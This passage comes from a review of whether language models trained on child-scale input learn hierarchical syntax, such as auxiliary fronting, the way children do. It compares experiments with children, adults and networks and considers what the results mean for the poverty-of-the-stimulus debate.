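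The rates look less negligible as totals. Estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five centre on about 30 million. At five words per sentence, that is six million sentences, which would include about 1,800 decisive questions at Nina's rate (14 in 46,499) and about 1,200 at Adam's. Whether this is enough depends on the learner, and Legate and Yang's yardstick assumes that two quite different rules need the same share of evidence. It also assumes that indirect evidence can be ignored. This may be the weaker assumption, since deleting the decisive questions made little difference to Yang and colleagues' networks, although those networks were close to guessing on questions anyway.

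One proposal is that children use indirect evidence by combining patterns. A child could learn the pattern *Is [thing] [action]ing?* from questions like *Is the bird cleaning?*, and a second pattern from phrases like *the cow who's small*. Using the second pattern to fill the [thing] slot in the first gives a question with a relative clause on the subject. In *Teaching the unlearnable*, Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020) searched recordings of speech to twelve two- and three-year-olds for both patterns. They found about 1,300 questions like *Is the bird cleaning?* but only 17 phrases of the exact form *the one that's lying down*, although similar phrases with other verbs are much more common.

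They tested the proposal by training 122 children aged four to six over five sessions. All the children practised simple questions. One group also practised phrases like *the bird who's sad*, and the other practised phrases like *the sad bird*. The groups did not differ overall in how many correct complex questions they then produced, though the first group doubled auxiliaries less often and did better on the first test question. Many of the children had probably mastered such questions already, so the study is weak evidence for or against the proposal.

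Even if children combine patterns, a nativist can ask why they treat *the cow who's small* as the same kind of unit as *the cow*. The proposal assumes that learners generalise in terms of phrases, which is the tendency in dispute. An empiricist can answer that the two phrases occur in the same positions, and that learning from shared positions requires no knowledge specific to language. Moisio and colleagues' transformers benefited from shared positions when phrases like *eating a bone* were attached to both subjects and objects.

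### Adults facing a held-out test

Experimenters can't control everything a child hears, but they can control the input when people learn an invented language. *Infinite use of finite means?* (McCoy, Culbertson and colleagues, 2021) gave 103 adults a test similar in design to those used on networks. Every word in the language belonged to a pair, such as *gri* and *klo*, and pairs could nest inside each other, as in *gri djirn vi fo cholm klo*, which has two levels of embedding. The 114 training sequences had at most two levels, so they fitted both a grammar that stops there and one with no limit. Test sequences with three levels distinguished the two grammars.

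The participants learned by pressing a button for each word as it appeared, and a wrong button restarted the sequence. They then judged 48 new sequences without feedback. In the longer ungrammatical sequences, two words from the second half were swapped. These sequences still had the right number of words of each type and a partner for every word, and any two neighbouring words could also occur side by side in a grammatical sequence. Participants therefore had to learn the nesting to tell these sequences from grammatical ones.

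Average accuracy was 61 per cent on sequences with two levels and 59 per cent on those with three, against 50 per cent for guessing. The thirty participants who scored at least 75 per cent on two levels got 83 per cent right on three. They accepted 87 per cent of the grammatical three-level sequences, all of which a learner who had stopped at two levels would reject, so people who learned the pattern extended it.

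The 75 per cent threshold serves the same purpose as the minimum in-distribution score for networks. But it excluded 71 per cent of the participants, so the result applies only to people who managed a hard task. Someone guessing has about a 4 per cent chance of passing, so the thirty who passed may include a few lucky guessers.

The experiment measures a different preference from the question task, because both candidate grammars nest and neither is linear. McCoy and colleagues note that the participants might have favoured unlimited nesting itself or might have preferred the grammar with fewer rules. Ahuja and colleagues gave the second explanation for transformers trained on varied sentences. People and networks could therefore behave alike for the same general reason, but the experiment can't confirm this.

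Adults also come to the task with years of language experience. McCoy and colleagues chose centre embedding partly because nesting at the end of a sentence is so common in ordinary speech that participants might have accepted deep versions from habit. *Children's Learning of a Semantics-Free Artificial Grammar with Center Embedding* points out that adults have strong general reasoning as well as linguistic skills, so their success does not show which they used and may not carry over to children. The closest network to an adult participant is one that has already learned a language from text, such as a pretrained T5 model. A network that starts from random weights is closer to an infant, though evolution has already shaped an infant's brain.

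### Instructions, practice and scoring

Differences in procedure can reverse a comparison between people and models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that large pretrained transformers did worse than people on agreement in nested sentences, and in some cases fell below chance. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and training, while the models were tested without any preparation. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the human training, they did better than the people and also handled deeper nesting. A reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

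A prompt may teach the model something, just as training may teach people, so their scores may not reflect only what they knew beforehand. A fair comparison should give practice to both or to neither. Lampinen's models had learned from huge amounts of text, so the result concerns how to test models, not what attention contributes compared with recurrence.

Yang and colleagues plot children and models on the same graphs, matching the size of each training corpus to the age by which a child would have heard that many words. They warn that the procedures differ too much for a direct quantitative comparison, and draw only the broader conclusion that children learn most of the constructions from less data than the models do.

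The warning matters for the question scores because the children and the models were scored differently. The children's graphed scores, 38 per cent for the younger group and 80 per cent for the older one, are Crain and Nakayama's percentages of fully correct questions. The models only had to prefer the correct question to the one that the linear rule produces, so they would score 50 per cent by guessing. A comparable score for the children would count only their correct questions and linear errors. They produced 101 correct questions and no linear errors, so both age groups would score 100 per cent. The rise from 38 to 80 per cent measures how much better older children are at producing long questions without mistakes, and is not evidence that they moved from the linear rule to the structure-dependent one.

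The binding scores better support the claim about efficiency. Children's scores rose from 57.5 per cent at about age four to 89.4 per cent at six, while the models' scores had levelled off at about 75 per cent after 100 million words. Here too, the children did a different task from the models.

Differences in procedure may affect absolute scores more than they affect which constructions are harder. Yang and colleagues' transformers did worse on questions with relative clauses like *who the boy did see* than on those with clauses like *who did read the book*, and children also master the first type later. This similarity in errors is real, but the cause need not be the same in both. The first type puts an extra noun between the subject and its verb, which could make it harder for almost any learner.

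### What children have besides words

Children usually hear a sentence in a situation that helps them work out its meaning. Fitz and Chang (2017) modelled this with a recurrent network that learned to produce sentences from structured representations of meaning, which they call messages. The network produced questions with relative clauses although its training data had none. During training it also made several types of error, including doubled auxiliaries, about as often as children do. It therefore resembles children in its final rule, its errors and part of its course of learning, a closer match than has been shown for most networks trained on words alone.

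But the researchers supplied the structure of the messages. A nativist can argue that this only moves the structure from grammar into meaning, and that we must still explain how children come to have meanings organised this way. An empiricist can reply that thoughts about who did what to whom need not be specific to language. Training transformers on meanings also strengthened their hierarchical preference, so the effect does not depend on one architecture.

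Intonation is another possible source of evidence, because speakers sometimes pause or change pitch at the edges of phrases. Crain and Nakayama doubted that it helps much, since listeners often fail to use such cues to work out which meaning a speaker intends. Vision does not seem essential, because blind children also learn language. These observations do not show which cues children depend on, but a network trained on transcripts lacks some of the evidence a child might use.

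Networks also have advantages over human learners. The networks in the ambiguous-training test learned from 100,000 examples, while McCoy and colleagues' adults learned from 114 sequences in a session of about 18 minutes. A network can also go through its training text many times, whereas children hear each sentence once.

### A retrospective on language models and infant syntax

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, reviewed nine studies of what models learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. Many came from the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train models on 10 or 100 million words. The reviewers conclude that these models do not consistently match people on tests of syntax, and that such work does not justify recent claims to have refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They add that the models' failures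 do not show that innate grammar is necessary either.

Bazin and colleagues make a strong criticism of the training procedures. Most of the models went through their text three to ten times, so a model trained for ten passes on 100 million words processed a billion. The organisers of the challenge defended this by arguing that people can return to experiences in memory, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no evidence for it. The studies also disagree about what a child-like corpus is. Some use only transcribed speech, and others use none.

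The highest score on BLiMP, 86 per cent, came from a model trained partly to fill gaps using the words on both sides. Gap-filling models did better overall than models that predict the next word. But a listener cannot use words that have not been spoken yet, so the model that comes closest to people's scores may learn in a less human-like way.

Bazin and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that language models systematically follow surface rules over hierarchical ones. For yes/no questions they rely on Yedetore and colleagues' networks, and Bazin and colleagues' table gives these a hierarchical preference of 26 per cent for transformers and 15 per cent for LSTMs. Elsewhere they say the same study found a preference for the hierarchical rule, contradicting their table. Their review does not cover Mueller and Linzen's transformer, which began 73 per cent of its test questions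 with the right auxiliary after learning from 5 million words of speech to children.

Bazin and colleagues also infer that models and children compute differently, because training on speech to children instead of Wikipedia often made little difference to scores. Two GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words each, one on CHILDES and one on Wikipedia, both scored 61 per cent on BLiMP. The inference depends on speech to children being important for how they learn language. But Bazin and colleagues acknowledge that children in some communities hear very little of it and still learn to talk, so the lack of effect in the models might be a similarity to children. The review provides little evidence about architectures because its LSTM results come from only two studies, which used the same trained networks.

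### What successes and failures imply about innate knowledge

Nativists and empiricists can draw different conclusions from the same network. The strongest form of nativism holds that any learner needs built-in knowledge specific to language to get the hierarchical rule from what children hear. A single network that really learned the rule without such knowledge, from input no richer than a child's, would refute this claim.

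A nativist can challenge each of these conditions. Researchers have spent years choosing transformer settings that suit language, which may have introduced some linguistic bias. Murty and colleagues' best result also came from a depth they had chosen for its hierarchical score. An empiricist can reply that no weight or equation refers to clauses, and that choosing a depth supplies far less information than a grammar. The second condition is harder to defend because most of the clear successes used artificial data, often with tens of thousands of centre-embedded statements. For the third condition, the usual test sentences do not exclude rules that count auxiliaries after words like *who*.

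Even a success that met all three conditions would show only that a general learner can find the rule, and children might still find it some other way. For example, if a transformer fronted the wrong auxiliary for a long time before learning the rule, that would be a reason to think children learn differently, because they rarely make that error. A nativist could still claim that children have an innate bias towards structure-dependent rules, but could no longer claim that they need one to learn the rule.

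A network's failure directly shows only that this learner, with this input and training, was not enough. Concluding that grammar is innate would require ruling out every other general learner, and conclusions about any one learner can quickly become out of date, as when the GRU learned a different rule under a different training objective. Failures across many architectures, objectives and kinds of text would make the nativist explanation more likely without proving it. Yang and colleagues interpret their own mixed results with similar caution. Their transformers did better than chance on all four constructions without direct evidence, which counts against innate syntax as the only route, but they learned less efficiently than children. Either the input contains structure that the models can't use, or children rely on something more than the statistics of text.

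Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, reviewed proposals for innate knowledge in five areas, including structure dependence, and argued that such knowledge would not make the child's task easier. A child born knowing that rules refer to main clauses still has to find the main clause in a stream of speech. Similarly, the tree-structured GRU adopted the hierarchical rule only when the researchers gave it the correct phrases. A nativist can reply that a child who had found the phrases from meaning or intonation would still need a reason to use them. The ordinary GRU mostly kept to the linear rule even with correct brackets in its input, so having the phrases does not guarantee a preference for rules that refer to them.

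Empiricists and nativists have to apply the same standard to successes and failures. If empiricists excuse a network's failure because it had no access to meaning, they also have to consider the advantage that a successful network got from repeated passes through its data. Nativists who dismiss a success because networks are not children can't use a failure as evidence about children.

Suppose that transformers and LSTMs learned from the same child-scale text under equally suitable training, and only the transformers adopted the hierarchical rule. Since neither has built-in knowledge of grammar, the difference would show that a general feature of a learner's design can decide which rule it adopts. Showing that transformers are the better model of a child would also require comparing the networks' errors. For instance, both kinds of network could be given Crain and Nakayama's sentences, with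 two different auxiliaries in each, at several points in training, and their doublings and linear errors counted. Fitz and Chang compared errors in this way for their own model, but no published comparison of transformers with recurrent networks appears to have done so.
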